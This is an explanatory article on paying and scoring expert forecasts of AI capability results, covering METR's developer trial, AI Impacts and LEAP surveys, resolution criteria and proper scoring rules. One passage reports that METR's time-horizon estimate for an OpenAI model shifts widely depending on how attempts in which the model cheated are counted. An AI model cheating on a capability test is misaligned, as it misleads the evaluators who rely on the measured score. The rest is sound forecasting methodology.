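# Paying experts to forecast AI capability results and scoring them against what was measured

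## What a paid and scored forecast survey is

A paid and scored forecast survey asks people to predict a study's result before anyone knows it, pays them by a formula that rewards accuracy, and compares their predictions with the measured result. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, offered 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning up to $50 each (about a third of them up to $100) to predict how AI tools would change the time experienced programmers need for their own work. On average, the economics experts predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and the machine learning experts predicted 38% less. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) then reported a trial in which the tasks took 19% more time with AI.

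Elicitation is getting people to state their beliefs as numbers by a fixed procedure. METR, for example, gave its experts a description of the study, the code repositories and the programmers' earlier experience with AI tools, and asked each to predict the trial's main estimate. Resolution means settling the question by comparing the forecast with the measured outcome, under rules written beforehand. A scoring rule is the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score or a payment. In the formal treatment in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the forecaster and the person paying agree on this rule in advance, so the payout depends only on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has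 a lower expected score.

The outcomes come from several kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, on which researchers score AI systems. A randomised controlled trial assigns people or tasks to different conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the condition. METR, for example, used a simulated coin flip to decide, for each programming task, whether the programmer could use AI. Trials like this measure uplift, the change in people's performance caused by giving them an AI system. METR found negative uplift, meaning that programmers did worse when they could use AI. An internal evaluation is a test that an AI company runs on its own models, often before release. These outcomes are the hardest for outsiders to check because companies often don't publish the tests in full.

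Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject. They choose superforecasters for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics, regardless of their knowledge of AI. METR recruited only domain experts, from two domains. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* mixes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists with high-performing forecasters, and answers a new set of questions each month.

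### Opinion surveys, markets and public predictions

The most quoted numbers about the future of AI come from opinion surveys, which may pay people to take part but don't pay them more for being right. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers in this way since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the earlier questions almost unchanged, so the series is good for tracking how opinion changes. The group ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The respondents gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. In the 2023 round the date was 2047.

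Nobody can pay for accuracy on a question like that, because nobody will know the answer for years. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave even odds that every task could be automated by 2042, but the even-odds date for every occupation was 2098. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a second such effect in the 2023 data. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues also warn that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

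Money would probably not cure this by itself. Wording can push a person who has no settled view, whatever the fee. Resolution does more, because once there is a result, two answers that far apart cannot both have been close to it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about human-level AI. Without them nobody can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. (Theirs is a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, so it is better as a map of the field than as independent evidence.)

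Prediction markets also resolve questions and pay participants. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. But a trader's earnings depend on the size and timing of his bets as well as his judgement, so a cautious trader with an excellent estimate can make less than a bold one with a mediocre estimate. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposal for testing AI forecasting agents, gives this as its reason for using proper scoring rules instead of trading profit, since changing the size or timing of a bet cannot improve the score. A market also produces only one price, while a survey collects a separate number from every forecaster, which lets researchers test whether economists did better than engineers. However, a market combines everyone's views automatically, whereas survey organisers have to decide how to combine them.

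Metaculus, a public forecasting site, falls between a market and a survey. It awards points for accuracy, and its headline forecast gives more weight to people who have been right before.

Some predictions are published first and graded later by someone else. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, did this for the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, he judged that the researchers had placed six too early and six too late, which is about what one would hope for from a median estimate. The 2022 respondents did badly on the same milestones. Nine events came sooner than they had predicted, and none came on time or later. But Alexander calls his grading subjective, and one case shows how much the results depend on it. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, and the judges counted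 this as playing well enough to win the World Series. The 2022 respondents predicted 2027 for the same milestone. They may not have heard of Pluribus, or they may have read the milestone more strictly than the judges did. The question can't be settled from the record because nobody wrote a resolution rule in advance.

Forecasters who publish their own predictions can also change the measure they use. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they used to predict when coding would be fully automated from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, because it was never clear what task length would count as full automation. They are open about the change, and it may well be an improvement, but it makes it harder to say afterwards what the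 forecast was and whether it came true.

### Why collect the forecasts first

People who have seen a result find it hard to remember what they would have guessed. A reader who learns that AI slowed down a group of expert programmers can quickly explain why (the programmers already knew their code very well, and the AI didn't) and conclude that the finding was obvious. The same reader could have explained a speedup just as quickly. A dated forecast removes the temptation to call the result obvious, for both researchers and their critics, because it records what people expected beforehand.

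The survey also gives researchers something to compare the result with. They normally test a finding against the hypothesis of no effect. The result of METR's trial was 19 percentage points from no effect, but 58 points from the economics experts' average forecast. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt argue in *Predict science to improve science* (2019) that such comparisons could reduce journals' bias against null results, meaning studies that find no significant effect, because a null result is more interesting when specialists had confidently expected a large effect. Vivalt adds in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, published in The Conversation, that a surprising result may mean either that the experts were wrong about the world or that something was wrong with the study.

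Some of the benefit comes before the study starts. Vivalt imagines a team that can test only one of ten policies. If forecasters agree about what a study of one policy would find, running it will change few minds, and the team can spend its money where they disagree. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a smaller-scale version, in which researchers look at the forecasts first and make sure to measure whatever the forecasters were most unsure about.

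The remaining reason is that, over time, scoring the same people on many forecasts shows whose judgement deserves weight. A decision-maker who has no trial to go on can then at least ask the people who have been right before. The experiments described below suggest that reputation is a poor substitute for such a record.

### What the forecasts measure

All of these uses rely on information about beliefs. METR's survey shows what 88 specialists thought in 2025. The study's only evidence about programmers' speed came from the trial, which had 16 programmers and 246 tasks. Without the trial, the figures of 39% and 38% would have looked like two professions reaching the same answer independently, and readers could easily have mistaken that agreement for evidence about AI.

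The beliefs are also narrower than they may look. METR asked forecasters to predict the estimate from its own trial, where the programmers had worked on large, mature projects for an average of five years. Someone could think AI greatly helps most programmers and still predict that it would slow these ones down. So a forecast of a trial combines an opinion about AI with an opinion about the trial, and a single number does not separate the two.

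### From weather forecasts to AI

Scoring probabilities began with weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing grading methods tempted forecasters to aim for a good score instead of an accurate forecast, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would do. He proposed that forecasters state a probability for each possible outcome. The grader would take the squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), add these up for each occasion, and average the totals over all occasions. In his example, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on three of them. The forecaster scores 0.19, where lower is better. Someone who knew only that it would rain on three days in ten, and so said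 30% every day, would have scored 0.42.

Brier's scale runs from 0 to 2 because it scores both the probability of rain and the probability of no rain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sets out the version now in common use, which scores only the probability of the event and runs from 0 to 1. Brier's figures must therefore be halved to compare them with modern ones. He had already tried the score on colleagues at the US Weather Bureau. Some objected, which he attributed partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

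Six decades later the Brier score became the standard measure of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, opened a tournament in which teams of forecasters put probabilities on world events over several years. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, helped lead one of the teams. He called its most accurate members superforecasters and published a book about them in 2015.

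In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 treatments in their own experiment would change people's output in a laborious task. Some treatments paid people per unit of work, and others relied on psychological motives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank, field or experience of the setting. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is arguably the more useful skill for someone choosing between them.

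The two then worked with Vivalt to build the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post a study and collect forecasts of its result. By 2026 it had gathered 76,313 predictions on 150 studies. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results by then. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field again did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. These findings from social science may not carry over to AI, but METR's experts also overestimated the effect of the treatment.

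Paid forecasts of AI benchmark scores followed in 2021, when the forecasting company Hypermind ran a prize contest on them.

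## Writing the question and fixing how the outcome is measured

Organisers can pay for accuracy only if everyone will agree afterwards on the right answer. "Will AI be good at coding by 2027?" is a poor question because two people could follow the same news and still disagree about whether AI had become good at coding. The question lacks resolution criteria, which are rules clear enough for a stranger to work out the answer.

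### Rewriting a vague question

"Good at coding" has to be turned into something measurable, such as the share of benchmark problems a model solves, the time it saves programmers, or the length of job it can finish alone. These measures can move in different directions, since a model may solve short, self-contained problems and still slow down a programmer who knows his own code well. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to ask its panel when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but forecasters know what they are.

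The organisers also choose the form of the answer. Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, and a question about a quantity with quantiles, which are values they think the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. Yes-or-no questions are easier to understand, but organisers learn little from them when the threshold is badly placed. If the longest time horizon turns out to be 40 hours, a question about whether it would exceed eight hours cannot distinguish a forecaster who expected nine hours from one who expected 40.

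"By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. There are also several dates to fix: when the model comes out, when someone tests it, when the result appears, and when forecasting closes. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with the closing date. Its survey was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and one question concerned the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Only people who answered after that could look up the new record. Organisers can avoid mixing forecasts made before and after a result by closing the survey before a known release, or by recording when each person answered and analysing the two groups separately.

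The next step is to choose the source that will settle the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done for the institute's panel, LEAP. Murphy and colleagues prefer reputable published data or research that they commission. If there is none, they plan to ask the panelists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value, which they call a nowcast. A panel that settles its own questions may reward people for sharing its mistakes. However, Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar pooled expert estimates proved accurate in hindsight, so the fallback is reasonable for a figure such as electricity use, which experts can estimate from other evidence. It is weaker where the experts disagree about what the question's wording means.

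The Forecasting Research Institute's post defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two different ways. The institute asked its panelists for the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The main text defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote requires "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. The footnote may be only a loose summary, but the difference could cause a dispute when forecasters are due to be paid.

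Published data can also change after people have forecast it. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist, and showed respondents a current figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the researchers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the original figure but just over four times the revised one. If a change of method doubles the source's next estimates, forecasters will be scored on something they were never asked to predict. Counting only the first published figure protects forecasters from this, but it also preserves any mistakes in that figure. Using the figure available about a month after the deadline is a fair compromise, because it leaves time to correct simple errors.

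In case the data never appear, it is better to name a substitute source in advance, or a judge who has no stake in the answer, than to cancel the question and pay nobody. Cancelling is the simplest rule, but it can distort the results. Organisations often stop running a benchmark because models have become too good at it, so cancelling would remove the cases in which cautious forecasters were most wrong.

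The last choice arises when the outcome is itself an estimate, as in any trial. Forecasters could predict the figure that the researchers will publish, or the effect that AI really has on people like those in the trial. METR asked for the published figure, and there is little alternative when forecasters are paid by accuracy, since nobody ever observes the true effect. A forecaster should give a wider range for the published figure, because it also includes the trial's own error. Suppose her uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a small trial's estimate will typically miss the truth by another 10. Her uncertainty about the published figure is then √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Assuming bell-shaped uncertainty, a range with an 80% chance of holding the true effect extends 13 points either side of her best guess, and one for the published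 figure extends 18. If she gives the narrower range when the organisers want the wider one, she will look overconfident for a reason unrelated to AI. The question should also name the exact analysis, because researchers can usually calculate several estimates from the same data.

With these choices made, the question might read:

> What is the probability that METR's public time-horizon page will show, at noon UTC on 31 January 2028, an 80% time horizon of 8 hours or more for an AI model that went on general sale on or before 31 December 2027? METR's central estimate settles the question, and a lower bound of 8 hours or more counts as yes. If METR gives several estimates, the one that treats cheating as failure counts. If METR has changed its set of tasks, the newest set applies. If METR has stopped updating the page, two judges who have neither made nor seen any forecasts will choose the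 closest published measurement. Later revisions do not count.

"On general sale" excludes previews such as the Mythos one, and the extra month gives METR time to test models that come out in December. The forecaster is predicting METR's estimate rather than the model's true ability. The new question is much narrower than the old one. Someone could answer it perfectly and still know little about whether AI helps ordinary programmers, so organisers who care about coding in general need several questions on different measures.

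### When the yardstick moves

The clauses about changed tasks and multiple estimates may look fussy. Three events in 2026 show why they are needed.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and 43 in the new version. A model that solved 40 of the original 50 would have scored 80%. If the correction only removed seven problems, that score would rise to 93% (40 of 43) if the model had failed all seven, or fall to 77% (33 of 43) if it had solved them all. The answer to a question about whether any model would reach 90% could therefore change from no to yes without any change in the model.

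Murphy and colleagues asked their panel in 2025 for the highest score that any model would achieve on FrontierMath by various dates. They raised any forecast below 19%, the best score at the time, to 19%, reasoning that the record could not fall. That is true of a fixed test, but after a correction it is true only if scores on the old problems still count. The criteria should state in advance whether they do. A rule that only the original problems count has a drawback, because Epoch AI may have no reason to keep testing models on problems it knows are faulty.

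In the second case, the test had no errors, but the score varied with the harness, the software that presents the test to the model and passes back its moves. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. On 3 September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

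A forecaster who had put an 80% probability on some model reaching 90% that month would get an excellent Brier score of 0.04 under the second harness, where the event happened. Under the standard harness, where it did not, she would get 0.64, much worse than if she had said 50%. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between models, so a question that used its preferred figure would have resolved to 62.7%. A question that used the highest score the foundation published would have resolved to 99.9%. Both questions are sensible, but the first is closer to measuring the model alone and the second to measuring what a developer can achieve with it.

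METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was even less stable. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher if those attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. A question about whether the model's time horizon would exceed 24 hours resolves to no on the lowest figure and yes on the other two. A forecaster whose median was 20 hours was off by about 9 hours, 51 hours or more than 250 hours. The exact error in the last case is unknown because METR gave only a lower bound.

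Question writers can't be expected to predict all of this, but they can name the version of the test, the harness and the treatment of cheating, and appoint someone to rule on the rest. That person should decide without seeing the forecasts. If serious doubt remains, the organisers can pay according to the ruling but publish the scores under each interpretation, so that others can see how much the choice affects them.

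### Grading the 2016 survey without criteria

AI Impacts' 2016 survey is a good test of what happens when someone writes the scoring rules after the forecasts are made. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the same 32 milestones as Alexander, which included folding laundry as well as a person, beating the best humans at the computer game StarCraft and writing a top-forty song. Researchers had estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

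Levermore graded whether an AI system had publicly met each milestone by February 2023, because nobody outside a laboratory can observe what it could have done if it had chosen to. That date was six and a half years after the survey, and he subtracted a year for building the system, which left five and a half years of forecasts to grade. Grading public achievements instead of what laboratories could have done probably made the researchers look worse on some milestones. They had given a 50% chance that AI would beat people at Angry Birds within four years, and a 90% chance within six. Levermore marked this milestone as not met, but perhaps no leading laboratory thought it worth trying.

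He judged that ten milestones had been met and that the researchers had expected about nine. His 90% range for the number met was 7 to 15, so he was very uncertain even though each milestone had already been either met or missed.

Some of the doubt came from wording. The milestones for sorting long lists and for writing simple Python programs described a system that would be given only certain information, such as a specification and some examples. Readers of Levermore's drafts objected that language models such as OpenAI's Codex learn from public code, which is full of sorting programs, and so have had far more help than the milestones allowed. Levermore thought "given" covered only what the system receives with the task, not what it saw in training. He counted both milestones as met, relying for list sorting on a system that was not a language model. Both readings are defensible, since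 hardly anyone in 2016 would have thought to write a rule about training data.

Two days after publishing his grading, Levermore changed two verdicts in response to readers' comments. He decided that AI had not met the StarCraft milestone, and that it had met one for explaining its own play in computer games. The number of milestones met stayed at ten. Both versions are still online, the original with a Brier score of 0.19 and the revised one with 0.21.

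The table of forecasts in Levermore's revised version shows that only one of those changes affected the score. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the survey's three probabilities, so a milestone with a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10 counted as 10% at the five-and-a-half-year mark. StarCraft counted as 50%, so its penalty was 0.25 whether or not the event happened. The milestone about explaining play counted as 10%, so changing the verdict from no to yes raised its penalty from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that raised the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

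Some disputes over outcomes affect the score more than others. The list-sorting forecast was counted as 50%, so the score is the same whichever way that dispute is settled. The Python forecast was counted as 10%, and reversing that verdict would bring the score back to 0.19.

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. Their score of 0.21 beat the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50% every time, and he found that they would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times later or sooner. His rounding also put them at a disadvantage. However, someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, and so said 31% for each, would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed hindsight to know the total, but the comparison suggests that the survey contained little reliable information about which milestones would come first.

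### The three scenarios

Most of the LEAP panel's questions name a number and a source and have caused little public argument. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about the use of AI in school classrooms because respondents read it in opposite ways despite extensive checking. A question about AI progress in general caused a larger dispute.

The organisers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. They asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for reality, with no option for "none of these". Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and can make a three-minute song as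 good as a major label's, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. She argued that calling this "slow" could shift respondents' idea of normal progress, and that anyone who expected AI to stall had no way to say so. She would have made near-stagnation the lowest option.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in the discussion below Bouchard's post, noting that such comments are not the institute's official position. He argued that respondents were choosing the best match, so anything slower than the slow scenario still belonged under "slow". Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, he said, and tired respondents give worse answers. He added that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy did agree that the report should have kept the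 words "best matching" when presenting the results.

This answers the complaint about the missing option. But under the organisers' rule, a complete halt in 2026 and four more years of substantial progress could both resolve as "slow", so readers cannot tell from the answers how many experts expected a halt. The reply also does not settle whether the labels influenced people. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that a large effect would have produced a mismatch with the panel's answers to other questions. Bouchard replied, correctly, that researchers cannot measure the effect of a wording when they have tried only one. They could measure it by giving randomly chosen halves of the panel different versions. Murphy said that LEAP was including tests of this kind.

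Bouchard later noticed a second problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked it out in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The organisers had asked for a share of votes but reported the answers as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid".

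An example adapted from titotal's shows the difference. A forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it comes and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The vote share she expects, on average, is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. LEAP's scoring penalises the square of the error, so she should answer 36% even though she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%. Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misunderstood what he was being asked to estimate, so nobody can be sure what the published average measures.

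The institute corrected the wording of its report after titotal raised the issue, but defended asking about the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the votes can be counted, so the organisers can pay for accurate predictions of them. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that asking about the group keeps one stubborn person's opinion from deciding the outcome. He also pointed out that the report's main findings are based on many other questions, and titotal accepted this.

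titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then adding separate questions about how the panel will vote. The organisers would pay only for the predictions of the vote. The direct answers would go unpaid, but readers would at least know what the experts thought about AI.

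## Paying for accuracy with proper scoring rules

Once a question has a definite answer, the organisers need a formula to set each forecaster's payment. An obvious one pays in proportion to the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose certainty in the right outcome earns $100, so a forecast of 70% earns $70 if the event happens and $30 if it doesn't. A forecaster who really thinks the chance is 70% expects 0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30, or $58, if she says so. If she claims to be certain that the event will happen, she has a 70% chance of $100, so she expects $70. Anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not expects to earn the most by claiming to be certain of it.

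Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same idea for forecasts of quantities, calling it the linear score. It fails there too, because forecasters can raise their expected score by assigning extra probability to the values they think most likely.

A proper rule removes this temptation. If lower scores are better, no report has a lower expected score, calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, than her true belief. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a higher expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp.

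A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not reward a forecaster for reporting her exact belief. A flat fee is proper because an honest forecast pays as much as any other. A rule that pays $50 whenever the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% is also proper. Someone who believes an outcome is 70% likely expects $35 from that rule whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%, so the organisers learn only which outcome she thinks more likely.

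### The quadratic rule for yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. The forecaster believes the event has probability p and reports q. If it happens, her loss is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, her loss is q². Her expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on her report, and (q − p)² is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise. So she minimizes her expected loss only by reporting q = p.

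An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21 for reporting it honestly. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises the average penalty to 0.25, since each is 0.2 away from 0.7. The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the outcome, so no report can avoid it.

To turn the loss into a payment, organisers can multiply it by any positive number and subtract the result from a fixed sum. Paying $50 × (1 − loss) gives the honest forecaster $39.50 on average and the one who says 0.9 only $37.50. Nobody can end up owing money, because the loss on a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1. (Some authors write scoring rules as rewards and others as losses. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards, so their formulas have the opposite sign from most recent ones.)

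Organisers may prefer to pay only for beating a baseline forecast, such as a market price. *Foresight Arena* does this by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. This preserves the incentive to report honestly, because the forecaster's report can't change the market's score. Dividing one score by the other can instead reward misreporting. Suppose the baseline gave an event a 10% chance, so that its loss is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30%, and is paid more for a lower ratio of her loss to the baseline's, does best by reporting about 0.5%, because her errors count 81 times as much if the event doesn't happen. Gneiting and Raftery note that such ratios are generally improper, although the advantage of misreporting fades if organisers average the scores over many independent questions before dividing.

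The proof also assumes that forecasts don't affect the chance of the event. McCarthy made this assumption explicit, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that the usual proper rules generally fail without it. In one of its examples, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads governments to impose social distancing, and cases then fall. Similarly, an AI company that saw a forecast of a poor test result might retrain its model before the test. Keeping the forecasts secret until the result is in prevents this, unless the forecasters work on the model themselves.

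### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she believes the probability of an event is p and reports q, her expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the score is strictly proper as well.

The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, her expected logarithmic loss is 0.61 if she reports 0.7, 0.69 if she reports 0.5, and 0.76 if she reports 0.9. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7 increases her expected loss by the same amount.

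The gap between the Brier and logarithmic scores widens near 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 1% chance of passing a dangerous threshold, but reports 0.1%. If her pay falls by $50 for each unit of loss, she can expect to lose less than half a cent by understating the risk under the Brier score, and about 70 cents under the logarithmic score. Organisers who care whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand should therefore use the logarithmic score, ideally on many such questions, since a single rare event probably won't happen and they will learn little from one question.

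The drawback is that the loss has no upper limit. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then occurs has an infinite loss, which no organiser can collect. Organisers can avoid this by accepting only probabilities between, say, 1% and 99%. Forecasters whose beliefs lie in that range still do best by reporting them honestly, and everyone else does best by reporting the nearer limit. But the limits hide the differences between small probabilities that made the score attractive, so organisers interested in rare events need wider limits and a larger budget. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

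When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the one that occurred. Suppose a model solves 41 of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and two forecasters each gave that result a 2% chance. They get the same score even if one put the rest of her probability on 39 and 40 and the other put it all on 5. Some statisticians think this is right, because a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. Weather scientists have generally wanted scores to give credit for near misses. For benchmark scores, the weather scientists seem to have the better case, since a forecast of 40 would have been nearly as useful as a forecast of 41.

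Organisers also need to stop forecasters from artificially inflating their scores. If forecasters submit a smooth curve over all percentages, the score uses the height of the curve at the result. A test of 43 problems has only 44 possible results, so a forecaster can put a thin spike on each of them and make the spikes as high as she likes. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a prediction contest in Southampton in 2005. Organisers can prevent it by asking for a probability for each of the 44 results.

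### Paying for a number

Many questions about AI have numerical answers, such as a benchmark score or the length of a task. Asking someone to "predict" a number doesn't specify which feature of her beliefs she should report. Suppose she thinks a model's time horizon has a 60% chance of being 10 hours, a 30% chance of being 20 hours and a 10% chance of being 100 hours. Her mean is 22 hours and her median is 10. Both are honest answers, and the payment formula determines which earns more.

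In the table, x is a forecaster's answer, y is the result, τ (tau) is the probability level of a quantile, such as 0.9, and F(z) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of z or less.

| Rule | Loss | Best answer | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | Her mean | Totals and averages matter, and extreme results are unlikely |
| Absolute error | The distance between x and y | Her median | One typical value is enough, and a few results could be extreme |
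| Pinball loss | τ(y − x) if y is above x; (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is below | Her quantile at τ | The organisers want a range, or care about one end of it |
| Continuous ranked probability score | ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz, where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise | Her whole distribution | Uncertainty matters across the full range of results |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a constant guess can score better than an informed forecast when the scoring formula doesn't match the question forecasters were asked. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. The statistician knew exactly how the simulation generated prices and always reported the true mean, while the optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician had the lowest average loss, at 5.07, compared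 with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist's average loss was 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97.

The statistician correctly forecast the mean, but absolute error rewards forecasting the median. The price was well below its mean on most days because a few very high days pulled the mean up. Gneiting added a forecaster who had the same knowledge but also knew that the payment used absolute error. That forecaster reported the median, which was a little under half of the mean, and lowered the average loss to 0.86.

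According to Gneiting, organisers can avoid this by telling forecasters the formula in advance, or by asking for a named quantity, such as the median, and choosing a formula for which that is the best answer. Doing both seems wise, because few people will work out from a formula that it rewards the mean.

Percentage error rewards low answers. If a forecaster thinks 10 hours and 100 hours are equally likely and answers 10, she will be either exactly right or 90% too low, so her expected error is 45%. If she answers 100, she will be either exactly right or 900% too high, so her expected error is 450%. Percentage error is nevertheless common, and between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three of the business surveys that Gneiting cites. It also seems natural for quantities such as time horizons, which can range from minutes to hundreds of hours. Scoring the difference between the logarithms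 of the answer and the result treats being ten times too high and ten times too low alike, which is probably what people who choose percentage error want.

### Paying for a range or a whole distribution

Pinball loss scores quantile forecasts by penalizing overestimates and underestimates at different rates. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each hour by which the result exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each hour by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by an hour therefore reduces the penalty by 0.9 if the result is higher and adds 0.1 if it is lower. These effects balance in expectation when the forecaster thinks a lower result is nine times as likely as a higher one, which happens at her 90% quantile. At 50%, the two rates are equal, and pinball loss is half the absolute error.

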